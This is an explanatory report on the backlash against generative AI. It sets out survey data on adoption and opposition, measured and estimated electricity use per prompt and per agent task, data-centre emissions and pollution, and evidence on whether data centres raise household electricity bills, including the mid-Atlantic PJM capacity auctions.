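# The public backlash against generative AI over energy, water, surveillance and data leaks, and its effect on adoption

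## What is the backlash about, and what counts as adoption?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. Since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, critics have blamed generative AI for straining power grids and water supplies, making mass surveillance cheaper, leaking private information and making online content harder to trust. Use has kept growing. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), about half of American adults now use chatbots, up substantially from 2024, but more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. Whether the backlash has slowed adoption depends a good deal on which complaint and which group you look at.

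### From a typed request to a running server

A chatbot runs on a language model. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for systems that learn to predict strings of text. During training, engineers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that shape its predictions. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. After training, the model generates each answer by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text, and each prediction uses a large share of its parameters.

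That is too much arithmetic for most phones and laptops, so it is done in data centres, which are buildings full of computers called servers that process and store data for people elsewhere. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, storage around 5%, networking equipment up to 5%, and cooling from 7% at the most efficient large sites to over 30% at less efficient ones. Companies build some data centres mainly for AI, but most also run email, banking, video and other online services, so figures for all data centres cover more than AI.

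*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google, describes how the company handles a request to Gemini. The text travels over the internet to the edge of Google's network, then over Google's internal network to an AI computer. This consists of one or more trays of accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic for AI models very fast, attached to a host machine with an ordinary processor and memory. The accelerators first process the whole request, then produce the reply piece by piece. They serve many people at once, in batches, because serving one person at a time would waste much of their capacity. Google keeps other AI computers switched on but idle in case traffic surges or a machine breaks down.

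Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Fans, pumps and chillers carry that heat away, and many sites evaporate water to do it. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity the whole building uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Google's campuses run at about 1.1. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) puts the American average in 2020 at 1.59, so the same computation on the same machine would have used roughly 45% more electricity in an average building than in one of Google's.

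### The units

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. For example, a 40-watt light bulb uses 200 watt-hours in five hours, according to *Measuring electricity*, a guide from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Larger units are multiples of these.

- A watt-hour (Wh) keeps that bulb lit for a minute and a half. Google's engineers put the median text request to Gemini at about a quarter of one.
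- A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 Wh, enough to light the bulb for 25 hours.
- A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh, a year's electricity for about 93,000 American homes. All the world's data centres together used 485 TWh in 2025, by the IEA's count.
- A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. It is a rate, and 1,000 households draw about that much between them on average. An ordinary data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, the IEA reckons, and a very large AI one can exceed 100.
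- A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a typical nuclear reactor, as Mueller (2021), in *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?*, explains.

Comparisons between data centres and households vary widely with the country whose homes are used. The average American home bought 10,791 kWh in 2022, according to EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024). Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, takes 2,500 kWh a year as typical in its *Summary of changes to energy price cap 1 July to 30 September* (2026). A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses as much electricity as about 81,000 of the American homes or 350,000 of the British ones.

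### Three kinds of backlash

"Backlash" here means organised or widespread objection to AI. It can take the form of a low opinion of the technology, political opposition to the buildings and power lines that serve it, or refusal to use it. Polling doesn't support treating these as one mood at different strengths, with dislike as the mildest form and refusal as the strongest.

*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports a survey of 1,320 American adults, conducted in June and July 2026 for the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Opinions of AI clearly varied with use. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to have a bad effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 54% of those who had not used it at all. But opposition to new data centres in their area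 was almost as common among the heavy users (60%) as among the non-users (64%).

Only 29% of heavy users expect AI to harm the country, so at most 29% can both expect harm and oppose a nearby data centre. That leaves at least 31% of heavy users who oppose one without expecting harm. The margin of error for a subgroup like this is wide, but not wide enough to reduce that share to zero. Among non-users, 46% did not predict a bad effect, so not using AI doesn't prove that someone objects to it.

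Caltech researchers found that high and moderate AI users were 20% more supportive of a very large data centre in their area, but the Annenberg researchers found almost no link between AI use and support. Overall, more than 60% of people in the Caltech study were still opposed. Most opponents aren't motivated by living near a data centre, since only 8% of them know of one near their home, according to the poll in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

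### How the argument got here

Criticism of AI's environmental impact predates ChatGPT. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) measured the power that chips drew while training several language models, multiplied it by the training times the models' developers had reported, and converted the result into carbon emissions. Their most famous figure, 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, is about five times what a car emits in its lifetime, fuel included. That figure was for an unusual case, an automated search through many possible model designs; training one such model once produced 192 pounds. Patterson and colleagues later recalculated the search's emissions using the hardware and data centre that Google had actually used, and cut the estimate by a factor of 88. Most of them worked for Google, which gave them both access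 to the records and a reason to prefer a low number. Between these two papers, Bender and colleagues argued that environmental impact should be the first consideration at this scale, that developers were gathering more training text than they could document, and that running a model for the public might eventually have a far greater impact than training it. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote in December 2020 that Google had fired her after a dispute over the Bender paper. Web searches for "large language models" rose sharply from almost nothing the following week, according to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021).

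Privacy became a prominent concern in 2023. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month that spring, and employers were trying to work out what staff might reveal by typing company material into a chatbot. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, suspects that some firms and workers under-reported their AI use in that early period for this reason. By 2025 the debate had shifted to land, power and permits. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that the share of American voters who supported building data centres in their local area fell from 51% in March 2025 to about 25% in April 2026. By the summer of 2026 protesters were rallying in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Criticism of AI crosses party lines, with Steve Bannon on the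 right and Bernie Sanders on the left both attacking it as a threat to working people.

### Counting users

Adoption means the share of people or organisations that use generative AI, together with how often they use it. At the end of 2025, one could accurately put American adoption at 12%, 18%, 41% or 78%. Allen's note explains where such figures come from.

| Who answers | What counts as a yes | Share, Nov.–Dec. 2025 |
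|---|---|---|
| Firms, each counting once | Any AI, in any business function, in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Workers | Generative AI for the job, at all | 41% |
| Workers | Generative AI for the job, at least once last week | 35% |
| Workers | Generative AI for the job, daily last week | 12% |
| Senior executives, with large firms counting for more | The firm uses any AI | 78% |
| Senior executives, with large firms counting for more | The firm uses language models | 54% |

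Most of the spread in adoption estimates comes from what the surveys count. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only about a quarter of the workforce, and the largest firms use AI most. If a town has nine two-person shops and a hospital with 182 staff, and only the hospital buys an AI system, which 50 of its staff use, then a survey could correctly report adoption as 10% (employers that have adopted AI), 91% (workers whose employer has adopted it) or 25% (workers who use it).

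Question wording can matter as much. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the phrase to cover any business function, and measured adoption rose almost immediately from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Firms were now reporting AI use in marketing and office work, which the old question had left out. Surveys of workers show higher adoption in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms show the reverse. The paper attributes most of that contradiction to the narrower American question.

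Adoption figures also depend on the time span a survey asks about. Half of American employees told Gallup in February 2026 that they use AI at work at some point in the year, but only 28% use it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which includes anyone who tried one once and gave up. For 2026, Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* gives the share who ever use one, which sounds more like a habit. If the new wording had any effect, it probably made the rise from a third to a half look smaller than it was. Definitions of frequent use also date quickly. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) count weekly use as frequent in British surveys from 2023 and 2024, and concede that this may look modest by 2026.

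Survey respondents interpret "AI" differently. Pew found that about half of American adults don't use chatbots, but only 21% told Annenberg researchers that they had not used AI in the past month. Annenberg asked about using or interacting with any sort of AI, and many people count voice assistants or navigation apps. Many others don't realise that such products use AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a 2024 study in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% knew it.

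Even so, some gaps remain. A Federal Reserve household survey in October 2025 found one worker in four using generative AI on the job, The Washington Times (2026) reported, while the worker survey in the table above found 41% a month later. Employers and employees can also contradict each other. Census researchers found staff using AI at firms that reported no adoption, and adopting firms that reported no staff use, according to TechInformed. A single adoption figure is therefore of little use without the question that produced it. A trend based on one unchanged question is much more useful, and the best American one comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), which asked workers every quarter, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

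AI companies also publish user counts, which are the hardest to interpret. The IEA notes that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how deeply people use AI, only figures the providers report. Each company decides what makes a user "active" and whether to count by the week or the month. Someone with accounts at three companies is included in all three totals. A worldwide total also doesn't show whether people in any one country are turning away.

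Most of the evidence on both opinion and adoption comes from the United States, with some from Britain and less from anywhere else. This is a serious limit for data centres, because the United States used about 540 kWh of data-centre electricity per person in 2024, roughly ten times as much as any other region, while Africa used less than 1 kWh. No other region yet has the industry on that scale, so American hostility to it may not carry over even to Britain. The British surveys that Stephany and Duszynski analyse stop in 2024, before the fights over data centres took off. Polls from these two countries also can't show how people in India, China or Nigeria regard AI, or how many of them have decided against using it.

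## How much electricity does generative AI use?

An ordinary text question to a chatbot uses about 0.3 Wh, enough to run a 100-watt television for eleven seconds. Nobody publishes a total for generative AI alone. The nearest figure is for data centres full of AI chips, which used very roughly 150 TWh in 2025, about half a percent of the world's electricity. Multiplying 0.3 Wh by the number of questions people ask chatbots worldwide gives a total far below 150 TWh, and much of the public argument comes from people who accept one of these figures and distrust the other.

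### What sets the energy of a request

Language models process text as tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Generating an answer one token at a time usually takes far more energy than processing the prompt, so energy use rises almost in proportion to the length of the answer.

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, put the main factors into a formula, which in its basic form is:

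energy per request = PUE × server power × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens the server writes per second

If a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 7.1 kW and generates 2,300 tokens a second across all its users, a 300-token answer takes up 0.13 seconds of its time. In a building with a PUE of 1.2, where cooling and other overhead add 20%, that answer uses 0.31 Wh. A larger model generates fewer tokens per second on the same server, so each token uses more electricity.

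The number of people a server handles at once matters enormously. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a server with two Nvidia chips. Working through maths problems one at a time, it wrote about 48 tokens a second. With 16 chat requests arriving every second, it wrote 1,494. The server drew about 1.4 kW in both cases, so a token cost roughly 30 joules when the machine had one customer and less than one joule when it was busy. (A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.)

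### Measurements of an ordinary prompt

Using Google data that outsiders lack, Elsworth and colleagues measured the power drawn by the machines that serve Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the host machines' processors and memory 0.06 Wh, machines on standby 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02 Wh. Counting only the chips, and only at the most efficient tenth of data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh, which is closer to what a typical bench test measures.

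The figure leaves out training, data storage, the public internet and the user's own phone or laptop. Oviedo and colleagues object that company disclosures give one "representative" query without revealing how long the answers were or which models and chips produced them. Google also calculated its median in a slightly unusual way. Its researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for whichever model handled the middle prompt. A small number of very energy-intensive prompts therefore barely affects the result.

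The median is a sensible way to tell users how much electricity a typical prompt uses, but estimating the load on a grid requires the mean. In the Microsoft simulation, the median query used 0.31 Wh, but serving a billion queries took 0.73 GWh (a GWh is a million kWh), or an average of 0.73 Wh each. Part of the difference is an allowance for spare machines, networking and uneven demand. Most of the rest comes from the minority of long answers.

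Older estimates were much higher. Many news stories relied on a 2023 calculation by Alex de Vries of about 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request. Oviedo and colleagues argue that estimates of this kind overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20 because they assume conditions no large service would run under, such as handling one request at a time. One of their examples is the IEA's 2025 estimate for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, which they adjusted to 1.25 Wh for comparison. Their simulation gave 0.06 Wh.

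All of the paper's authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, and their simulation assumes that servers are kept busy. A service with idle servers would use more electricity per query. Still, their estimates don't look low next to outside measurements. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, they estimate 0.39 Wh, while the academic benchmark ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh for the chips alone. Ritchie compares company figures with public benchmarks in *How much electricity does AI consume?* and arrives at 0.1 to 0.6 Wh for text queries, so the dispute over short text answers is more or less settled.

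De Vries's estimate may also have been roughly right when he made it. Google reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and only 1.4 to fuller use of its machines. Per-prompt figures more than a year old are therefore probably no longer useful.

### Reasoning models, agents and video

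A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that such a query, with a median of 5,000 tokens, uses 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much as their ordinary query. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports a larger gap based on benchmark data, in which one model's chips used 0.05 Wh per query with reasoning switched off and 7.6 Wh with it on.

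Luo and colleagues found a much smaller increase. Switching reasoning on made their model write 21% more tokens on one set of maths problems and 75% more on a set of hard competition problems, while the energy per token hardly changed. The two results are compatible because their model already wrote about 6,000 tokens per competition problem with reasoning off, which left less room for growth. Energy use depends mainly on how much text the model writes, whatever the mode is called.

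AI agents carry out a task in many steps, running programs and reading files along the way. Luo and colleagues tested an agent on 50 real software-repair tasks. The tasks used an average of 0.83 kWh each, about as much as the server uses in 35 minutes. The agent used 63 times as much energy per token as a busy chat server.

Most of the 63-fold difference in energy per token between the agent and busy chat serving comes from running one task at a time. The same machine used 32 times as much as busy chat serving when it did maths problems one by one, so the agent's way of working adds only about another factor of two. The agent rereads a growing record of its work at each step, and its chips sit nearly idle while the server runs a test. A commercial service can fill those pauses with other customers' requests, which a single test server with one agent cannot.

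According to the IEA, generating a high-resolution image can use ten times as much energy as a short text query, and generating a video can use hundreds to thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution.

### A day of use, next to a television

Someone who sends a chatbot 20 ordinary questions a day, at 0.3 Wh each, uses 6 Wh. A colleague who gives an agent ten software tasks might use about 40 Wh on each. That figure assumes about 51,000 tokens per task, as in Luo and colleagues' study, and the rate Oviedo and colleagues estimate for large models on busy servers. It is probably low because it leaves out much of the agent's rereading. The 0.83 kWh that Luo and colleagues measured is probably high for a commercial service, though their model was also smaller than the ones most professionals use.

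| A day's use | Electricity | Hours of a 100-watt television |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary chat questions | 6 Wh | 0.06 (under four minutes) |
| 20 questions to a reasoning model | 78 Wh | 0.8 |
| 10 agent tasks, busy commercial server | about 400 Wh | 4 |
| 10 agent tasks, one agent alone on a server | 8,300 Wh | 83 |

The chat user's electricity use is too small to notice on a meter. The agent user's daily use is comparable to an evening of television on the lower estimate, and to more than a quarter of an average American home's daily electricity use on the higher one. Anyone who calls the footprint of "using AI" negligible or outrageous should specify which kind of user they mean.

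### The world total

The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, but total consumption has still risen. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity use that year grew by 17% across all data centres and by 50% at AI-focused ones, compared with 3% for electricity demand overall. Greater efficiency encourages more use, and people are moving to tasks that need more energy.

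In the IEA's central projection, data centres' electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. Use at AI-focused sites more than triples to about 465 TWh, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025. These sites would therefore account for a little under a third of data-centre electricity in 2025 and about half in 2030. The figures only approximate generative AI's use, because AI chips also do other work, such as ranking posts and recommending videos, and some generative AI runs elsewhere.

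The IEA bases this projection on how many servers manufacturers ship and expect to ship, then estimates how much electricity those servers will use. This avoids guessing how many prompts people will send, but it assumes that buyers will find power and customers for all the servers, so the projection could be too high. The IEA thinks a much faster rise before 2030 is unlikely because of shortages of chips, grid connections and turbines, but it sees more uncertainty after that.

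A newer outlook from November 2026 differs little from earlier ones. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports a total of about 1,000 TWh, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) also reports a possible doubling.

Data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the projected growth in global electricity demand to 2030. Their share is much larger in the United States. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that US electricity demand will grow by close to 2% in 2026, led by data centres, air conditioning and industry.

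### How a tiny prompt and a huge local load can both be real

In mid-2025 ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the average prompt uses 0.34 Wh, without explaining how the company arrived at that figure. At that rate, ChatGPT's prompts would draw an average of 35 MW, as much as two or three ordinary data centres. The IEA calculated that 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each would use 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of the electricity data centres use.

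The IEA has been monitoring 21 very large AI sites in the United States by satellite, each designed for between 600 MW and 5 GW. Most of that capacity can't be for text chat. It could be for training, video, agents and business uses that never appear in public user counts, but none of the companies that publish per-prompt figures has disclosed how it will divide its capacity among them.

Even the split between training and use is unclear. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish et al., 2026) cites an Amazon estimate that use accounts for nearly 90% of a model's lifetime energy, and the IEA agrees that the balance has shifted decisively away from training. But Oviedo and colleagues think the greatest strain on grids comes from training, the speed of adoption and the concentration of new capacity. These claims can both be true, because a training run concentrates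 its demand in one place, while use can be spread over many. Amazon and Microsoft know how their own servers are divided between training and use, but this information isn't public.

Neighbours notice data centres' electricity use because it is concentrated. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but 20–30% in the states, cities and regions where they cluster. Of the 21 giant sites, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, and many will draw far more power than the city does. Their combined capacity tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW, and power lines and generating plants take much longer to build. Because thousands of AI chips work in step, a site's demand can also swing by more than half its capacity within a second, which can disturb the voltage on the local grid.

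Some alarming figures for local demand are too high, though. By January 2026 large customers, mostly data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW to the main Texas grid, whose record peak demand is 85 GW. Much of that capacity will never be built, and the IEA warns against treating such requests as forecasts. A town that hears of a 1 GW proposal may likewise get a much smaller site or nothing. Whether the sites that do get built raise household bills depends on who pays for the new lines and power stations.

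### Carbon emissions

The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, still only about 2% of the power sector's total. In its November outlook, it expects these emissions to rise 70% by 2030, less than the growth in data centres' electricity use, which implies somewhat cleaner power.

Companies' emissions figures per prompt depend heavily on the accounting method. Google's figure of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a median prompt uses the "market-based" method, which credits a company for clean power it buys, even if that power enters a different grid from the one its servers use. Google's 2024 emissions were 94 grams per kWh by this method and 345 by the "location-based" method, which counts only the grids that supply the data centres. With the location-based method, the prompt's electricity would account for about 0.08 grams instead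 of 0.02, excluding the manufacture of the hardware.

Both numbers are tiny, but the choice of method matters more for the company's total. There are reasonable arguments for each. Long-term contracts can get wind and solar farms built that otherwise wouldn't be, and technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate renewable contracts in 2025. But a server running at night on a gas-heavy grid still runs mostly on gas.

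### Gas turbines, diesel generators and the air nearby

Some data centre developers are planning their own on-site gas-fired power stations, mostly in the United States, rather than waiting for a grid connection. The IEA estimates that 15–27 GW of on-site gas could be powering data centres by 2030. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building. A 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025, and most operators would still prefer a grid connection.

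People living near data centres worry more about air quality than carbon. Burning gas releases nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. Data centres also regularly test their diesel backup generators, which emit nitrogen oxides and soot. The best-known dispute is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaigning legal group, counted 35 turbines in aerial images, although xAI had applied for a permit for 15. The county health department approved the 15 that July.

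The most widely quoted estimate of the health cost is in *The Unpaid Toll*, a 2024 paper by Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech. They estimated the pollution from chip manufacturing, backup generators and the power stations that supply data centres, then used a US government model to convert it into illnesses, early deaths and dollars. They put the cost for American data centres at up to about $20 billion a year in 2030. For Virginia's backup generators alone, they estimated $220–300 million a year, assuming the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow.

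The cost rises and falls with that assumption. Virginia's legislative audit commission, which studied the industry in the same year, concluded that operators use the generators very little and that existing rules largely limit the harm. The national figure is also the top of a range, covers all data centres and not just AI, and depends on how fast the grid gets cleaner. Most of its dollar value comes from the price the government puts on an early death, not from medical bills.

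A company can reasonably argue that a solar farm in another state offsets its carbon dioxide, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere. But the solar farm does nothing for people breathing nitrogen oxides a mile downwind of a turbine. The useful evidence for them is how many hours the turbines run, what filters they have, and what monitors in the neighbourhood record, none of which a national dollar total shows.

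## Do data centres raise household electricity bills?

Data centres probably did not raise the average American household's electricity bill before 2025, and may have lowered it a little. Since June 2025 they have almost certainly raised bills for many households in the mid-Atlantic states, where power stations are in short supply. Most of the increase in recent years was ordinary inflation, though many Americans blame data centres for all of it. According to Utility Dive's report on the July update of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), residential rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, while the average price across all customers rose 3% after adjusting for inflation.

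### Two effects on the same bill

Part of every electricity bill pays for wires, transformers and power stations, which cost nearly the same however much electricity people use. A data centre that runs day and night buys a lot of electricity and so covers part of those fixed costs, which leaves less for everyone else to pay.

The rest of the bill pays for fuel and for power from wholesale markets. In these markets, the grid operator accepts offers from power stations, cheapest first, until it has enough to meet demand, and pays every accepted station the price of the last offer. New demand therefore raises the price of the electricity households already buy. Where supply is tight, it also raises the capacity price, which a grid operator pays power stations to be available at times of peak demand. New demand may also require new power lines.

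A hypothetical town buys 1 billion kWh of electricity a year. Its utility pays 4 cents per kWh for wholesale power and $80 million a year for wires and other fixed costs, so the average price is 12 cents per kWh. A data centre then opens and uses 250 million kWh a year, a steady 29 MW. For simplicity, everyone pays the same price per kWh, and each home uses the American average of 10,791 kWh a year.

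| Situation | Fixed costs | Wholesale power | Average price per kWh | A home's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $80m | $40m (4 cents) | 12.0 cents | $1,295 |
| Data centre, spare capacity | $80m | $50m (4 cents) | 10.4 cents | $1,122 |
| Data centre, tight supply, new lines at $20m a year | $100m | $75m (6 cents) | 14.0 cents | $1,511 |
| The same, but the data centre pays for the lines | $80m | $75m (6 cents) | 12.4 cents | $1,338 |

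If the data centre pays for its own lines, most of the increase disappears, but the town's other customers still pay 2 cents more per kWh for wholesale power. If the town needed no new lines, the wholesale price could rise by 40%, to 5.6 cents, before the data centre left anyone worse off. In practice the limit would be lower, because large customers usually pay less per kWh than households do.

Market prices also reach some households faster than others. In some states utilities own their power stations, and regulators set rates to cover the cost of those stations. Elsewhere utilities buy power on the market and pass the price on.

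### The evidence up to 2024

Comparing states with many data centres to states with few is misleading, because companies may choose to build where they expect power to stay cheap. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects where data centres go but has no other connection to electricity prices. They used the length of interstate highway in each state under the 1947 federal plan. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to run along those highways, and the planners could not have known what electricity prices would be in 2020.

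The study covers the contiguous United States from 2015 to 2024. Watten and colleagues first used highway mileage to predict each state's data-centre capacity, allowing for its population, economic output and household electricity sales. They then tested whether households paid lower electricity prices where predicted capacity was higher, allowing for differences between years and between 16 regions. A 10% rise in capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4%.

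Highway mileage is a weak instrument. Its F statistic, which measures how well it predicts data centres, is 7.8, and economists usually want at least 10. Watten and colleagues therefore used a test that stays valid with weak instruments, and estimated that doubling capacity lowers prices by between 1.4% and 12.1%. That rules out a price increase, provided that highway mileage affects prices only through data centres once population and economic output are taken into account. This is hard to be sure of, because Pennsylvania, for example, has much more interstate than Delaware, which is in the same regional group, and the two states differ in many other ways that could affect electricity prices.

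The paper's other estimates are smaller. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the instrument is stronger (F = 21.6) and the effect is half the size. Ordinary regressions without the highway instrument show rates falling by 1% or less when capacity doubles, and an analysis of year-to-year changes shows no effect. Watten and colleagues suggest that the savings take time to appear. They also calculate that data centres cut the average household's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but they use the larger ten-year estimate to do so. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 would give about 3%. The safest reading seems to be that data centres either had no effect on rates or lowered them by a few per cent.

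Watten and colleagues attribute their result to cost spreading. They put wholesale power at about 4 cents per kWh and the extra cost of a new gas plant at under 4 cents, even at today's inflated prices. The total is below the average retail price, so serving a new customer lowers the average. This only works while companies can build new plants, and Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result. They list several existing limits, including a backlog of gas turbine orders, transformer shortages, tariffs on Chinese solar panels and federal delays to wind and solar projects.

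Two of the three authors work for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that gets most of its funding from power companies, and the third works for Watershed, a climate-software company. Power companies profit from selling more electricity, so they have some financial interest in this conclusion. The paper has no funding statement.

Researchers without that interest found a similar pattern. The US Department of Energy funded *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), an analysis by Wiser, Barbose and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. It found that states where electricity use grew tended to have lower prices, while states where it shrank had higher ones. Large amounts of data-centre demand didn't seem to change this. These are correlations, and high prices could themselves drive customers away. The researchers also warn that the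 past "may not be a prelude", and give the mid-Atlantic grid as the example.

Electricity prices have risen most steeply since 2019 in the Northeast and on the West Coast. The Berkeley researchers link these increases to spending on wires, storms and wildfires, natural gas prices, and state renewable-energy and rooftop-solar policies. California had one of the largest price increases while its electricity use fell.

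### Paying a fair share can still raise everyone's bill

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by Beer, Chan and colleagues at the consultancy E3, presents the data-centre industry's case. It examined 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers have subsidised data centres. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, paid for the report and reviewed it before publication.

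That finding covers only subsidies, meaning cases where data centres pay less than the costs they cause. Beer and colleagues say themselves that new demand can raise rates even when every customer pays its proper share, as in the imaginary town, where the data centre pays for its own lines and bills still go up. In an earlier study funded by Amazon, E3 compared what each Amazon site paid with what it cost the utility to serve it, and found an average surplus of $3.4 million a site. That comparison leaves out any effect the site has on the market price that everyone else pays.

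E3 also studied Virginia for the state legislature's audit commission and found that data centres there were paying their share of the cost of power stations and wires. It concluded that further rapid growth was unlikely to lower rates in the near term without a lot of new generation and transmission.

Beer and colleagues do report some evidence of higher prices. A Georgia Tech working paper by Yue and Zeng compared American counties before and after their first data centre opened, between 2010 and 2024. Residential prices rose 3.6% where the utility served few other counties. The typical data centre in the study was only 10 MW, and the counties that attracted one may already have been growing faster than others. Still, it makes sense that the effect would be easiest to find at small utilities, which have fewer customers to share costs.

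### The mid-Atlantic grid

PJM runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for 13 states and Washington, DC, with about 66 million residents. Its territory includes northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the world. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a safety margin, and holds an auction in which power station owners offer to have their plants available that year. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of the auction for 2028/2029.

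| Year of supply, from June | Price per MW per day | Value of the auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (price cap) | $16.4 billion |

The 2024/25 price was the lowest in over a decade, so the elevenfold rise since then exaggerates the change. The latest price is about double the 2018/19 price of $164.77. But the last three prices would have been higher without caps, which PJM adopted after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor. Utility Dive reports that the 2026/27 auction would have cost $3.2 billion, or 20%, more without the cap.

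At $325 per MW per day, each kilowatt a home draws at peak times costs about $119 a year, compared with $11 at the 2024/25 price. A home that draws 3 kW at the peak would pay about $356 a year for capacity if its utility bought all its capacity at auction. Many utilities don't, because they own power stations or have long-term contracts, so PJM warns against treating the auction's value as the cost to customers. PJM expected the 2026/27 auction to add between 1.5% and 5% to some customers' bills, according to Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction*.

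PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much less each capacity auction would have cost without data centres. It attributes to them $6.3 billion (38%) of the cost of the latest auction and $29.4 billion (46%) of the cost of the last four (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). For the fully exposed home above, a 38% share would be at most $135 a year.

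About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the 2027/28 auction was for sites that had not yet been built, Utility Dive reports. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

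Other analysts put more of the blame on PJM. Beer and colleagues break down the $241 rise in price from 2024/25 to 2025/26. Growth in peak demand, nearly all of it from data centres, added $121. Plant retirements and changes to the auction rules added $171, and two other changes took off about $50. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, argue that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost residents of its region $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on energy and data centres to the industry.

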